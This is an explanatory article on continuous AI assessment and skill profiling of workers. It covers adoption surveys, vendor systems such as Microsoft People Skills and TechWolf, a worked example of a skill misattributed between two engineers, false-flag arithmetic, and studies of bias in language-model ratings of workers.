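# Risks when AI agents continuously assess and profile workers for employers

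## What does it mean for AI to assess workers continuously?

Continuous AI assessment of workers means using AI systems to keep a running estimate of what each person at a company can do and how well they are doing it. The systems draw on the records that work leaves in computers, such as emails, support tickets, recorded calls, program code, scanner logs and sensor readings. An employer can use the estimate to assign tasks, set pay, or choose whom to train, promote or dismiss. The practice grew out of simpler software that has timed, scheduled and scored workers for years, and most of the evidence of harm comes from that older software.

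Four terms overlap in this field and are easy to confuse.

Electronic monitoring is the automatic recording of what workers do. A warehouse scanner does this when it logs the second at which a worker takes each item off the shelf, even if nobody opens the log.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, evaluate or discipline workers, in whole or in part. The standard example is a ride-hailing app that chooses which driver gets the next passenger. The OECD study *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) also includes software that only partially automates a manager's tasks, with or without AI, such as a program that drafts a shift roster for a supervisor to approve.

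The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, explicitly including performance at work. A call centre profiles its staff when it runs their recorded calls through software and stores a politeness score for each of them.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and data sources to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. If a manager asks an agent to prepare a software engineer's half-year review, the agent might search the engineer's code changes, open the linked tickets, read colleagues' comments, and draft the review. This task would draw on electronic monitoring, and it would be both profiling and algorithmic management.

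### From the stopwatch to the office

Employers measured work closely long before computers. In the early twentieth century the American engineer Frederick Taylor promoted time study, in which an observer with a stopwatch timed each small movement in a job and used the times to set a standard pace for everyone. An observer could time only a few people at once. In *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025) see Taylor's principles in the way software now splits up and routinises work. Cheap computing and mass data collection have made possible a scale and scope that they consider new.

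The term "algorithmic management" comes from *Working with Machines*, a 2015 study by Min Kyung Lee and three colleagues of drivers for the ride-hailing apps Uber and Lyft. The drivers had no supervisor in the usual sense. Software assigned their trips, adjusted prices and evaluated their performance. Riso and colleagues point out that the research challenged how platform companies presented themselves, as neutral technology firms connecting independent entrepreneurs with customers, because a company that allocates and grades work is doing what managers do.

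Ordinary employers followed as sensors and software became cheaper, and the COVID-19 pandemic sped up this shift because managers wanted to monitor people working from home. The change can look undramatic. At two Swedish logistics companies in the Eurofound review, workers used to get their picking lists from a manager and now get detailed instructions from a handheld device. They mostly found the new system constraining and stressful.

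Platform work is still more heavily monitored than conventional employment. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) summarises a survey of people who do professional work remotely through online platforms, in which three-quarters of participants reported constant time tracking and two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications. By comparison, Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that 19% of EU employees say a computer program monitors their performance. The two surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so this comparison is rough. Conventional employers also tend to leave more decisions to human managers than platforms do.

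### Six functions

*Algorithms at Work* (Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, 2020) divides algorithmic management into six functions, two for each of a manager's basic jobs: directing, evaluating and disciplining people. Researchers still widely cite this scheme.

Software can direct workers by restricting what they can see or do, as when a delivery app hides the destination until the courier accepts the order. It can also recommend an action, which steers the worker's choice but leaves it open. For example, a prompt on a call-centre worker's screen suggests offering the customer a discount.

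Evaluation consists of recording and rating. Recording means electronic monitoring. Rating turns the records, or the opinions of customers and colleagues, into a score or rank.

The two forms of discipline are replacing and rewarding workers. A platform replaces a low-rated worker by deactivating their account and giving their jobs to somebody else. It rewards high scorers with better shifts, bonuses or first pick of the work.

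Continuous assessment falls mainly under recording and rating. Together, these two functions produce a skill profile, a stored list of skills and scores attached to a named worker. The profile affects the worker only when an employer connects it to the other four functions. A mistake in the rating then results in a lost shift or a missed promotion, often some distance from where the mistake occurred.

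### What an agent changes

Riso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of software that already manage workers. Rule-based systems apply fixed "if-then" instructions and do not learn. AI-driven systems find patterns in large amounts of data and make predictions that are only probably right.

At a company help desk, a rule-based tool might flag anyone who closes fewer than fifteen tickets a day, and an employee who thinks the flag is wrong can count the tickets. A predictive model might estimate how likely each employee's customers are to complain. This estimate is harder to check, but it is still a single number based on a known set of inputs. An AI agent could go further in five ways.

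An AI agent can read the text of tickets, call transcripts and chat messages, whereas most older tools needed counts, timestamps or star ratings. Some employers, though, already had software that analysed the tone of calls.

An AI agent can also assess workers continuously, revising its estimate of a worker after every ticket. Scanners already recorded work continuously, but employers usually judged it at intervals, in a monthly ranking or an annual review.

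An AI agent can also combine tickets, calendars, chat logs and training records. These have tended to sit in separate systems, and someone had to spend time joining them. Together they can reveal things that none of them shows alone. For example, a calendar full of hospital appointments may explain a slow fortnight in the ticket log, but the employer may have no business knowing about the appointments.

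The output also changes, because an agent can write a judgement in words, such as "handles billing disputes well, struggles with database faults". This reads like a colleague's considered opinion, and the employee has no formula to rework to check it.

Finally, the agent can act on its assessment if the employer gives it access. It can route the database tickets to someone else, book a training course or send a warning, and each of these changes the record it uses for the next assessment. For example, an employee who no longer gets database tickets cannot show improvement at them.

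None of this necessarily makes an assessment worse. Judging workers by ticket counts penalizes those who take difficult cases, and a system that reads the cases could in principle detect that difficulty. Whether agents do so reliably is a question of validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure.

Researchers also disagree about how far employers let software act alone. In the Eurofound review, some research holds that current systems generally need guidance and input from human managers, while other research finds that managers' responsibilities are passing increasingly to algorithms. Both views rest on work from before agents were common in offices. In 2024, CEC European Managers, which represents managers, was already citing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for ordinary office work, as a tool that automates some monitoring of tasks and teams.

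### How common is it?

The most recent figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion poll, that the European Commission published on 14 October 2026. It covered small, medium and "mid-cap" companies (those somewhat too large to count as medium). According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of them use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The poll counted tools that only make recommendations as well as tools that make decisions. About 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated.

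The 42% may include firms that do not manage staff by algorithm, because the most common use was customer service and a shop with a chatbot on its website could be counted. The 36% for monitoring performance and productivity is more relevant, but the press reported it in two ways. EUbusiness gives it as a share of all the enterprises interviewed, while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives it as a share of the companies that already use the tools. The second reading is almost certainly right, because customer service scored 47% on the same question, and 47% of all firms cannot use the tools for customer service if only 42% use them at all. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, also describe the 36% as naming a current application. On that reading,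 about 15% of all the surveyed firms (36% of 42%) use AI or algorithmic management to monitor performance.

The figures in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* look much higher by comparison. The 2024 survey covered 6,047 managers at firms with 20 or more employees in six countries. A firm counted as an adopter if it used software for any of 15 tasks, from allocating schedules to keeping a performance leaderboard. By that definition, 90% of firms in the United States use algorithmic management, compared with 79% in the four EU countries surveyed (France, Germany, Italy and Spain) and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the US managers reported that their firms used software for at least ten of the 15 tasks.

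Riso and colleagues collected the wording of several other surveys. The table shows those surveys' results on monitoring, or on the closest item each survey included, alongside those of the OECD and the Flash Eurobarometer.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | 36,644 workers | A computer programme monitors their performance "to a large extent" or to some extent | 18% of EU workers |
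| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | 70,316 workers | Leaderboards or dashboards run "with little or no human input" | 12% of EU workers |
| OSH Pulse, 2025 | 28,220 workers | "The organisation where you work" uses digital technologies to supervise or monitor work and behaviour | 25% of EU workers |
| Special Eurobarometer 554, 2024 | 26,415 members of the public | "Digital technologies, including AI" monitored workers often or all the time, in a current or previous workplace | 24% of respondents |
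| ESENER, 2024 | Over 41,000 establishments | Machines, systems or computers monitor workers' performance or behaviour | 7% of establishments |
| OECD employer survey, 2024 | 6,047 managers | The firm provides at least one of seven monitoring tools | 67% of firms in four EU countries |
| Flash Eurobarometer, 2026 | Small, medium and mid-cap firms | The firm uses AI or algorithmic management to monitor performance and productivity | 36% of users, about 15% of all firms |

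Much of the range from 7% to 67% comes from differences in who is counted. Worker surveys count people, while employer surveys count firms, so a company that monitors a single department is an adopter even if most of its staff never encounter the software. Workplace size also affects the figures, because the tools are concentrated in larger workplaces and ESENER, a health and safety survey, covered a much broader set of workplaces than the OECD did.

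Much of the remaining difference between the survey results comes from wording. The OECD's seven monitoring tools include software that tracks working time, which a great many firms have. AIM-WORK asked about systems with little or no human input, which excludes cases where a manager checks a dashboard and then decides. Special Eurobarometer 554 mentioned AI by name and let people answer about previous jobs, either of which could have raised its figures. Workers can also report only the monitoring they know about.

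All of these figures include simple software. The OECD even counts tools that collect data on workers without processing it, and it attributes its high totals to this broad definition. None of the survey questions is specific to AI agents, so these figures don't provide a sound estimate of how many workers agents assess. The closest measure is an OECD survey item on monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails, the kind of material an agent can read. Riso and colleagues report that 6% of European employers did this in 2024.

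Older software has also reached some jobs much more than others. Eurofound finds it most often among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, and in finance, information and communications, and transport. Managers and professionals report less of it. Their work was hard to count, but much of it consists of documents, messages and meetings, so agents may closely assess the occupations that have so far been assessed least.

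### The four risks

Continuous assessment increases surveillance because a system that reads everything to judge skill also collects much that an employer does not need to know. Eurofound already associates simpler performance monitoring with greater job strain. Opaque ranking means that people can lose shifts, pay or promotion because of a score they cannot see or dispute, and 27% of the managers using such tools told the OECD that being unable to follow the software's logic was a problem. Workers can also game the score by changing their behaviour to raise it without improving the work, as when a platform driver fakes a GPS position. Power is unequal because the employer enters a pay negotiation or disciplinary meeting with a detailed and growing record of the worker, who has nothing comparable.

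## How does an AI system turn everyday work into a skill profile?

Employers have usually found out what their staff can do by asking them, in CVs, self-assessment forms and annual reviews. People seldom update this information, so it soon goes out of date. Skills inference estimates people's skills from records of their work, without testing or asking them.

The best-documented commercial system is People Skills, part of the Microsoft 365 office software. Microsoft's post *Announcing People Skills general availability and new Skills agent* (Mighell, 2025) reported that the system already covered more than 100,000 Microsoft employees and that ten customers were trying it. A second Microsoft post, *People Skills* (Bajaj, 2026), reported that it had thousands of business customers by March 2026.

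Most of these systems collect traces of work, link each trace to a person, look for evidence of skill, match that evidence to a list of skills and sometimes estimate how skilled the person is. They then update the profile from time to time and show it to managers, who may use it in decisions.

Joan, a hypothetical support engineer, works at a company that sells payroll software. In three months she closes 180 tickets: 130 about tax settings, 40 about logins and 10 about small database faults. She also writes hundreds of chat messages and spends several hours a week helping colleagues by phone. Her employer's system reads the tickets, emails and chats but does not record phone calls.

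### Collecting the traces

According to Microsoft, People Skills reads activity in documents, emails, chats and meetings. It also uses job titles and whom each person works with most. It draws only on Microsoft 365, so it could read Joan's messages about a ticket but not the ticket itself, which is in her company's separate support system.

TechWolf sells software that infers workers' skills from records of their everyday work. Its *Skill Inference* lists projects, memos, meetings and tickets as places where people display their skills. In January 2025, the personnel software company Workday (2025) announced that it would use TechWolf on its own workforce. The software would look for skills in Jira, where teams track tasks and faults, and in Salesforce, which holds sales and customer records.

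The American healthcare company Johnson & Johnson relied more on personnel files. Eastwood reports in *How companies can use AI to find and close skills gaps* that, for a programme that began in 2020, the company chose four data sources: its HR system, its recruiting database, its training system and one project management platform. With those sources, Joan's profile would depend heavily on her CV and the courses she had taken, and very little on her tickets.

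Software can also collect traces from speech, such as polite drive-through greetings that usually went unrecorded in the past. In February 2026, Burger King was testing headsets with an OpenAI-powered assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that Patty tells workers how to make menu items, warns managers when stock is low, and can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". Burger King planned to offer the wider platform to all its US restaurants later that year.

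Joan's phone calls still leave almost no evidence of her skills. The company's phone system may log that she spoke to a colleague for forty minutes, but not that she explained how to rescue a customer's data. Microsoft warns that People Skills may perform less well for people who spend little time in Microsoft 365, such as frontline and field workers. It may also perform less well for soft skills, which recorded activity may not show clearly.

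### Linking a trace to a person

TechWolf's *How unlocking skills lies in capturing business data* points out that most business data describes the work more than the people who do it. But an email identifies its sender, and a ticket usually identifies the person who closed it. Linking a ticket about a broken database to the employee who closed it makes it a record about that employee too.

That link can be wrong even when every field in the ticket is correct. Suppose Joan's colleague Tom gets three tickets about badly damaged databases. Each time, he phones Joan, who talks him through the repair while he types the commands, and then he closes the ticket. The ticket system now lists three difficult repairs under Tom's name as evidence of his skill, and Joan's record doesn't show that she helped.

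Press accounts disagree about whether Burger King's assistant, Patty, scores individual workers. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI to Make Sure Human Employees Say* reports that it scores them on friendliness. Burger King denies this, telling Durbin that the tool is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* reports that managers see combined figures for a location. If the company's account is right, Patty monitors speech electronically without building a skill profile of anyone. But if the figures came with times attached, a manager would still know whose manners they described on a quiet shift when only one employee was taking orders.

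### Extracting evidence and matching it to a list

Suppose one of Joan's tickets ends with this note: "March payroll failed after the tax-code update. Corrected the table, re-ran the calculation, explained the difference to their accountant." A keyword search would find "payroll" and "tax". A language model can also infer that she diagnosed a fault and explained a technical matter to a customer.

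People Skills uses OpenAI's language models for this reading. Mighell writes that Microsoft combines them with game theory and "simulated agent personas", which suggests that the models examine the same material in several roles. The post doesn't explain what each role does. Office 365 for IT Pros' *People Skills Rolling Out Within Microsoft 365* (2025) calls the software an AI agent, but the software does one set job on a fixed schedule, which makes it closer to a data-processing routine than to an assistant that a manager can give any task.

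The software then has to express its findings in terms an employer can search and count. Microsoft supplies a library of skills produced with its subsidiary LinkedIn. Office 365 for IT Pros counted 16,297 skills in it in June 2025. Each entry includes a description, related skills and the roles that tend to require the skill. According to Microsoft's *Set up People Skills*, an employer can delete entries, import its own list of at least 20 skills, and link skills to particular job titles.

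The model assigns the closest matching skills in the library, and these can overstate what the evidence supports. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who creates a document on front-end development, the part of programming that deals with what users see. The system might tag this person with front-end development, web development, React or Angular. React and Angular are competing toolkits, and many developers know only one.

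A skill that is missing from the list cannot appear in the profile. Joan may be the only person who remembers how the 2015 version of the payroll software stored its tax tables. Her colleagues depend on this knowledge, but a general skills list is unlikely to include it.

Job titles also influence the profile. Microsoft says the software uses them as context about a person's role and infers a title if one is missing. Joan's profile may therefore partly describe what support engineers usually do, whether or not she does it.

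Johnson & Johnson used a far shorter list of 41 skills, such as master data management, sorted into 11 groups. It started with 4,000 technology staff before extending the programme to other parts of the business. Eastwood reports that the company picked skills it expected to need in five to ten years. This is a sensible basis for planning training, but it makes the profile a poor guide to how well people do their present jobs. Joan could be the best payroll troubleshooter in her office and still score close to zero on most of the 41 skills.

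### Estimating a level

People Skills labels a person with skill names, and Microsoft mentions no score or level in its description of the process. Someone who has written one document on a subject could get the same label as an expert.

Johnson & Johnson's system estimated employees' skill levels on a scale from 0 to 5. The company also asked employees to rate themselves on the same scale, and it treated the scores as usable if the two differed by less than one point. If the software gave Joan 2.4 for a skill, the scores would pass if she rated herself 3 but not if she rated herself 4. This check can't detect an error that the software and the employee share, or show which score is right when they disagree.

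Accounts differ on what kind of model produced the scores. Eastwood writes that it was a large language model, while MIT Sloan's *What is skills inference?* describes a machine learning model that the company trained for the purpose. Tona, Someh and Leidner, in *Developing a Digital-First Workforce*, also refer to machine learning. Whichever account is right, the system scored employees for a planned exercise, and none of the accounts describes it as an AI agent.

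Neither Microsoft nor TechWolf publishes a formula, but even a simple one shows how much the earlier steps matter. Suppose Joan's employer uses software that grades the difficulty of each database ticket from 0 to 5 and averages the grades to get a person's level. Joan's ten small faults get a 2 each, so her level is 2.0. Tom has five small faults at 2 and the three hard repairs at 5, so his level is (5 × 2 + 3 × 5) / 8, or about 3.1.

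| | Joan | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Level according to the ticket system | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Level if Joan gets credit for the three repairs | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The software ranks the two engineers in the wrong order, even though it read every ticket correctly and graded every repair fairly. A better language model would not fix this unless the tickets or messages mentioned the phone calls. If Tom had written "thanks for the help with the restore" in the team chat, a system that combined tickets and chat messages might have detected that help.

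### Checking and updating the profile

People Skills shows employees the skills it has inferred and lets them confirm or delete each one. Microsoft also uses their answers to measure quality. Its administrator guide, *People Skills*, states that the company tracks how often users confirm and reject suggestions. Bajaj writes that early adopters report accuracy of "around 80%+" when they check their profiles.

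That figure is Microsoft's own claim, and the post gives neither the number of people who checked nor the method. If it is a confirmation rate, it also leaves out every skill the software failed to suggest. Joan might confirm eight of ten suggestions, which would count as 80%, even though the software never suggested her skill at repairing databases. Employees may also confirm a flattering suggestion that isn't quite true.

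TechWolf's claims are even harder to assess. TechWolf's *How AI maps workforce skills without bias* promises a "complete, objective, and constantly updated view of skills" from more than 15 specialised models. The company's product page advertises testing for accuracy and bias, but has carried an unfilled placeholder where the results should be. TechWolf says that each answer links to the tasks and systems it came from, which would help with checking. With those links, Joan could at least find out that Tom's level is based on three tickets she remembers well.

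Johnson & Johnson let employees and their managers review and adjust the estimates. The University of Gothenburg's *AI for mapping employee skills*, which summarises a study of the programme, describes this as compensating for "AI blind spots". A manager who knew about the phone calls could correct Joan's level, but one who didn't might see no reason to change it.

Profiles also change without anyone editing them. People Skills normally recalculates every 30 days and ignores activity more than 90 days old. An employee who returns from four months of parental leave has no activity recent enough to count, so the next calculation would be based on little more than a job title. TechWolf instead builds a timeline of how each person's skills develop, which could preserve older achievements but also gives the employer a longer history of each person.

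In March 2026 Microsoft extended the inference to employees with E3 and E5 licences, its standard subscriptions for large organisations. Previously, employees needed a licence for Copilot or for Viva, Microsoft's range of workplace products. The employer must still have some Copilot licences, and an administrator has to turn the extension on. Bajaj presents the change as a way to cover most of an organisation's workforce. Microsoft recalculates these employees' inferred skills only every 180 days. If the 90-day limit applies to them too, about half of what they do between calculations never counts.

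### Who can see the profile and who can switch it off

Microsoft's *Privacy, sharing, and access controls in People Skills* sets out what workers and administrators can each control.

| Function | Default | What the worker can do | What the administrator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inference of skills | On for Copilot and Viva users | Opt out | Make it opt-in, or turn it off entirely |
| Showing skills to colleagues | On | Opt out | Make it opt-in |
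| Individual skills | AI suggestions appear as unconfirmed | Confirm, delete or add skills | Bar the AI from assigning particular skills |
| The whole service | On | Nothing to set | Turn it off for chosen people or groups, which deletes their skills data |

The defaults matter because many people never open such settings. If Joan does nothing, the software infers her skills and shows them to colleagues in grey. Skills she has confirmed appear in blue with a tick. Microsoft's *Overview of People Skills* explains that suggestions she neither confirms nor deletes stay on her profile as inferred skills.

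A separate setting lets the administrator send skills data to Viva Insights, Microsoft's workplace analytics product. The data includes skills the employee has not confirmed. If the administrator later stops the transfer, data already in Viva Insights stays there. Microsoft suggests that employers turn off some or all functions for regions where a works council, an elected body of employee representatives, requires it.

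According to Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills*, HR analysts get aggregate data, while managers and leaders can view aggregate and individual data for their teams. Johnson & Johnson, by contrast, removed names from the data it used for planning, and executives saw heat maps of skills by region and business line. Employees could compare their own scores with the requirements of a job they wanted, and anyone could opt out.

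### From profile to decision

Microsoft intends People Skills to help employees find colleagues with particular expertise, choose courses and develop their skills, and to help leaders plan. It says the service is not designed for behavioural monitoring, performance management, or decisions on promotion or pay. But Microsoft also makes the customer's administrators responsible for deciding how the organisation uses the data, so the restriction is a statement of purpose that depends on the employer to respect it.

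Some of the uses that Microsoft promotes come close to the ones it warns against. Bajaj lists project staffing and informed decisions about hiring and organisational design. Choosing Tom over Joan for a database project is a staffing decision, but if the project leads to a promotion, the profile has influenced the promotion too. How an employer uses such a system also affects how the EU AI Act classifies it.

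Johnson & Johnson told its staff that the scores would not affect performance reviews. Nick van der Meulen of MIT, who co-wrote the case study, told Eastwood that this promise helped win employees over and reduce bias in their self-ratings. People who expect a score to affect their pay have a reason to inflate it. Use of the company's professional development tools rose by 20% after the first round. The University of Gothenburg also links the platform to more internal moves and fewer resignations in digital jobs. These are associations in one company that was changing much else at the time, so they don't show how much the profiles contributed.

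An employer can also tie scores directly to discipline and even job loss. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Drivosity, an app that many Domino's delivery drivers have to run on their phones. It uses GPS data to score each trip from 1 to 100, rather than inferring skills from text. Drivers who fall below 85 get a reprimand, and too many low scores can lock them out of the app, which they need to work.

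### What agents do with the profiles so far

In the systems above, scheduled software produces the profiles, and agents are mainly used afterwards to answer questions about the results. Microsoft's Workforce Insights Agent shows leaders the structure and skills of their teams, and its Learning agent recommends courses to employees. Microsoft offers both through Frontier, its early-access programme. TechWolf sells agents that help plan a workforce and draft redesigned jobs for a person to approve. It also lets customers ask Claude or Copilot questions about skills.

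Smart Reports, a newer product, analyses the work itself. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, introduced it in October 2026 for organisations that pay for Claude Enterprise. An administrator picks a team and a period of up to 28 days, and Claude analyses a sample of its sessions with that team. The report groups the work by type, estimates what it cost and counts sessions that were personal or produced nothing usable. InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026) reports that Smart Reports is off by default and hides users' names unless the organisation chooses to show them. *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議* (何, 2026) reports that it also will not answer questions about health, union activity and other sensitive subjects. Like Microsoft, Anthropic warns customers against using the tool to judge individual performance or make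 employment decisions.

The vendor has announced and documented the Smart Reports function. An employer could also set up an ordinary office assistant to report on the person using it, although Jeong, Pham and colleagues knew of no real case by June 2026 (*AI Snitches Get Glitches*, 2026).

Microsoft, TechWolf and Anthropic also don't describe these products as running the whole process alone, from reading someone's work to changing their job. In Joan's company, an agent that did so would detect Tom's higher level, send him all the difficult database tickets and recommend him for promotion before any manager had looked at the three repairs. Today a manager would more likely ask an agent who should lead a database project, get Tom's name, and make the decision without knowing about the phone calls.

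## How accurate are the profiles, and whom do they misjudge?

If Joan's company ran its software on the same tickets again, it would probably get the same levels, 2.0 for Joan and 3.1 for Tom. Scores that repeat like this are reliable, but they are valid only if they measure what they are supposed to measure. These two don't, because Joan talked Tom through his three hardest repairs. An employer can check reliability by running the software twice, but checking validity takes separate evidence of what people can do, such as a test in which Joan and Tom each repair a damaged database alone.

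### Using a skill, having it and doing the job well

A ticket about a repaired database is good evidence that somebody used a skill, but weaker evidence that the person named on the ticket has it. For example, Tom may be named because he typed the commands, even though he couldn't have made the repair without help from his colleague Joan. AI tools can make these records even weaker evidence of a person's skill, because an employee can now hand in working code that a model wrote, and the record may look the same as if the employee had written it.

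People also have skills they aren't using. In a quarter when no customer asks about the 2015 version of the payroll software, Joan's records don't show that she knows it. Software that treats missing evidence as a sign of low skill will underrate anyone whose current job doesn't use what they know.

A skill profile could be entirely correct and still be a poor basis for a bonus, because performance depends on more than skill. Joan may have every skill her job needs and still close tickets slowly because her customers run the oldest software or colleagues keep phoning her for help.

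### Why most flags can be wrong

Some employers use scores to flag workers who seem to be doing badly. Even when the scores are fairly accurate, the flags can be wrong more often than right, because most workers are not doing badly.

Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, 50 of whom underperform. A test for underperformance that is right 90% of the time for both groups would catch 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950.

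| | Underperforming | Performing well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags (32%) are correct. A manager told that the test is "90% accurate" could easily assume that a flagged worker is 90% likely to be underperforming.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because software that never flagged anybody would be useless but still right about 950 of the 1,000 workers, or 95%. The false-alarm rate is more informative. If the company cut it from 10% to 1%, the test would wrongly flag nine or ten people instead of 95, and more than four-fifths of its flags would be correct.

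Continuous assessment also creates more chances for error. Suppose the software checks everyone once a week and wrongly flags 1% of good workers each time, with errors independent from week to week. A good worker gets through one week without a flag with probability 0.99, and through 52 weeks with probability 0.99⁵², or about 0.59. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is therefore about 41%.

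This calculation assumes the errors are independent, so that a wrong flag in March doesn't make another in April more likely. That is plausible if the errors come from random variation in a model's answers, but wrong if they come from something lasting, such as an accent that speech software mishears. In the extreme case, the same 1% of good workers get a false flag every week and the other 99% never get one.

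The company's 950 good workers receive about 490 false flags a year, whether the errors are independent or concentrated on the same people. If the errors are independent, almost 390 people are flagged, most of them just once. If the errors are as concentrated as possible, nine or ten people get 52 flags each.

An employer might try to deal with false alarms by acting only when someone has three or more flags in a year. If errors are independent, this reduces the share of good workers who face action from 41% to about 1.5%. It doesn't help people whom the software misreads every week, because their many flags will look like solid proof against them.

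### What changes a model's rating

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested how 18 language models rate call-centre workers, using transcripts of 3,000 real calls. All three researchers worked at Observe.AI, which sells software to call centres. The models answered yes-or-no questions like those quality reviewers use, such as whether the worker greeted the customer. The researchers then changed a detail that should not matter and counted how often the answer changed.

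| Detail changed | Average flip rate across the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Worker's name, suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Worker's name, suggesting another religion | 6.3% |
| Worker's gender (name and pronouns) | 6.8% |
| How politely the worker speaks | 6.9% |
| Summary of the worker's past scores | 9.0% |
| Name plus a religious expression such as "God bless" | 9.2% |
| Customer's status, such as VIP | 9.6% |
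| Name plus words associated with an ethnic group | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

Some flips are noise, since a model can answer differently when it reads the same transcript twice. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the lowest overall flip rate, changed 5.4% of its answers after an edit and 1.3% when it reread the same transcript. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 10.9% and 9.0%, so noise could account for most of its flips. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer on rereading, but it changed 10.6% of its answers after edits that had nothing to do with the work.

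The flip rates do not show which groups the models disadvantage, because a change from yes to no counts the same as a change from no to yes. The 6.8% rate for gender is therefore compatible with models favouring women, men or neither on average. The results for disability do not show a direction either. Adding a neutral mention of something like a screen reader moved the models' "improvement" scores, which accompany their coaching advice, by an average of 3.8 points out of 100. Changing the worker's gender moved them by 3.5 points.

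Old coaching notes had a far larger effect, moving the improvement scores by 25.6 points. Part of that may be reasonable, because a coach who knows that someone has struggled with empathy has reason to return to the subject. But a note from last month should not affect whether a model marks the worker as having said hello. A system that keeps a running estimate is likely to have access to its earlier judgements, and if it uses them to make the next one, a single mistake can influence many later scores. The errors would then not be independent, and a three-flag rule would give less protection than a calculation assuming independence suggests.

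When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues explicitly told eight of the models to be fair, flip rates fell by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in seven of them and rose slightly in the eighth. Larger models generally had lower flip rates than smaller ones from the same developer, so the newest models may do better than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. Four models that agreed with human labels 79% to 83% of the time had flip rates from 6.3% to 10.9%, so choosing a model for its accuracy does not ensure a low flip rate.

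These were language models answering set questions, not AI agents carrying out assessments by themselves. But an agent would rely on the same kind of model and would probably have more old notes to read.

A model's answers to general questions are a poor guide to how it will rate individual people. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on workplace topics, and all ten gave answers that favoured female managers and older workers. A model that gives such answers could still mark down a particular woman's calls.

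Dialect can cause errors before any model rates a call, because software first has to turn the speech into text. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam, Lake and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial systems on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, but any remaining gap would affect the same workers call after call.

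Dialect can also affect judgements of written text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although the texts did not mention race. These judgements were based only on short texts, and a model with months of someone's work to read might rely less on dialect.

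### The preference for AI-written text

Language models also tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several models write new versions of each. When the models acted as recruiters, most preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. By the paper's measure, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models.

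The researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations and found that applicants who had their résumés written by the same model the recruiter used were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. If 10% of the human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 12% to 16% of the AI-written ones would. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

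Xu and colleagues attribute the bias partly to models recognising their own style. Telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé, or taking a majority vote that included smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. A preference for good prose doesn't explain why that instruction made a difference, though the AI versions may also have been better in ways that the quality controls missed. Human employers like polished writing too, and Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which help from writing software led to more hiring.

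A similar bias could affect current employees. Suppose Tom asks an AI assistant to write up his tickets, and the company's profiling software uses the same model. He could be rated at a higher level than Joan, who writes her own notes, even if he wasn't trying to raise his score. This is an inference from an experiment on résumés, which did not involve employees' records.

Employees who write in a second language have a particular reason to use such an assistant and may benefit from the bias if they do. But they have more to lose if their employer penalises AI-written work, because detection programs are more likely to mistake their own writing for AI's. Liang, Yuksekgonul, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found that seven such programs wrongly attributed an average of 61% of the essays by non-native writers to AI.

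Buying a more capable model may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse. In the call-centre experiment, by contrast, larger models were usually less affected by irrelevant details about the worker.

### Work that leaves few traces

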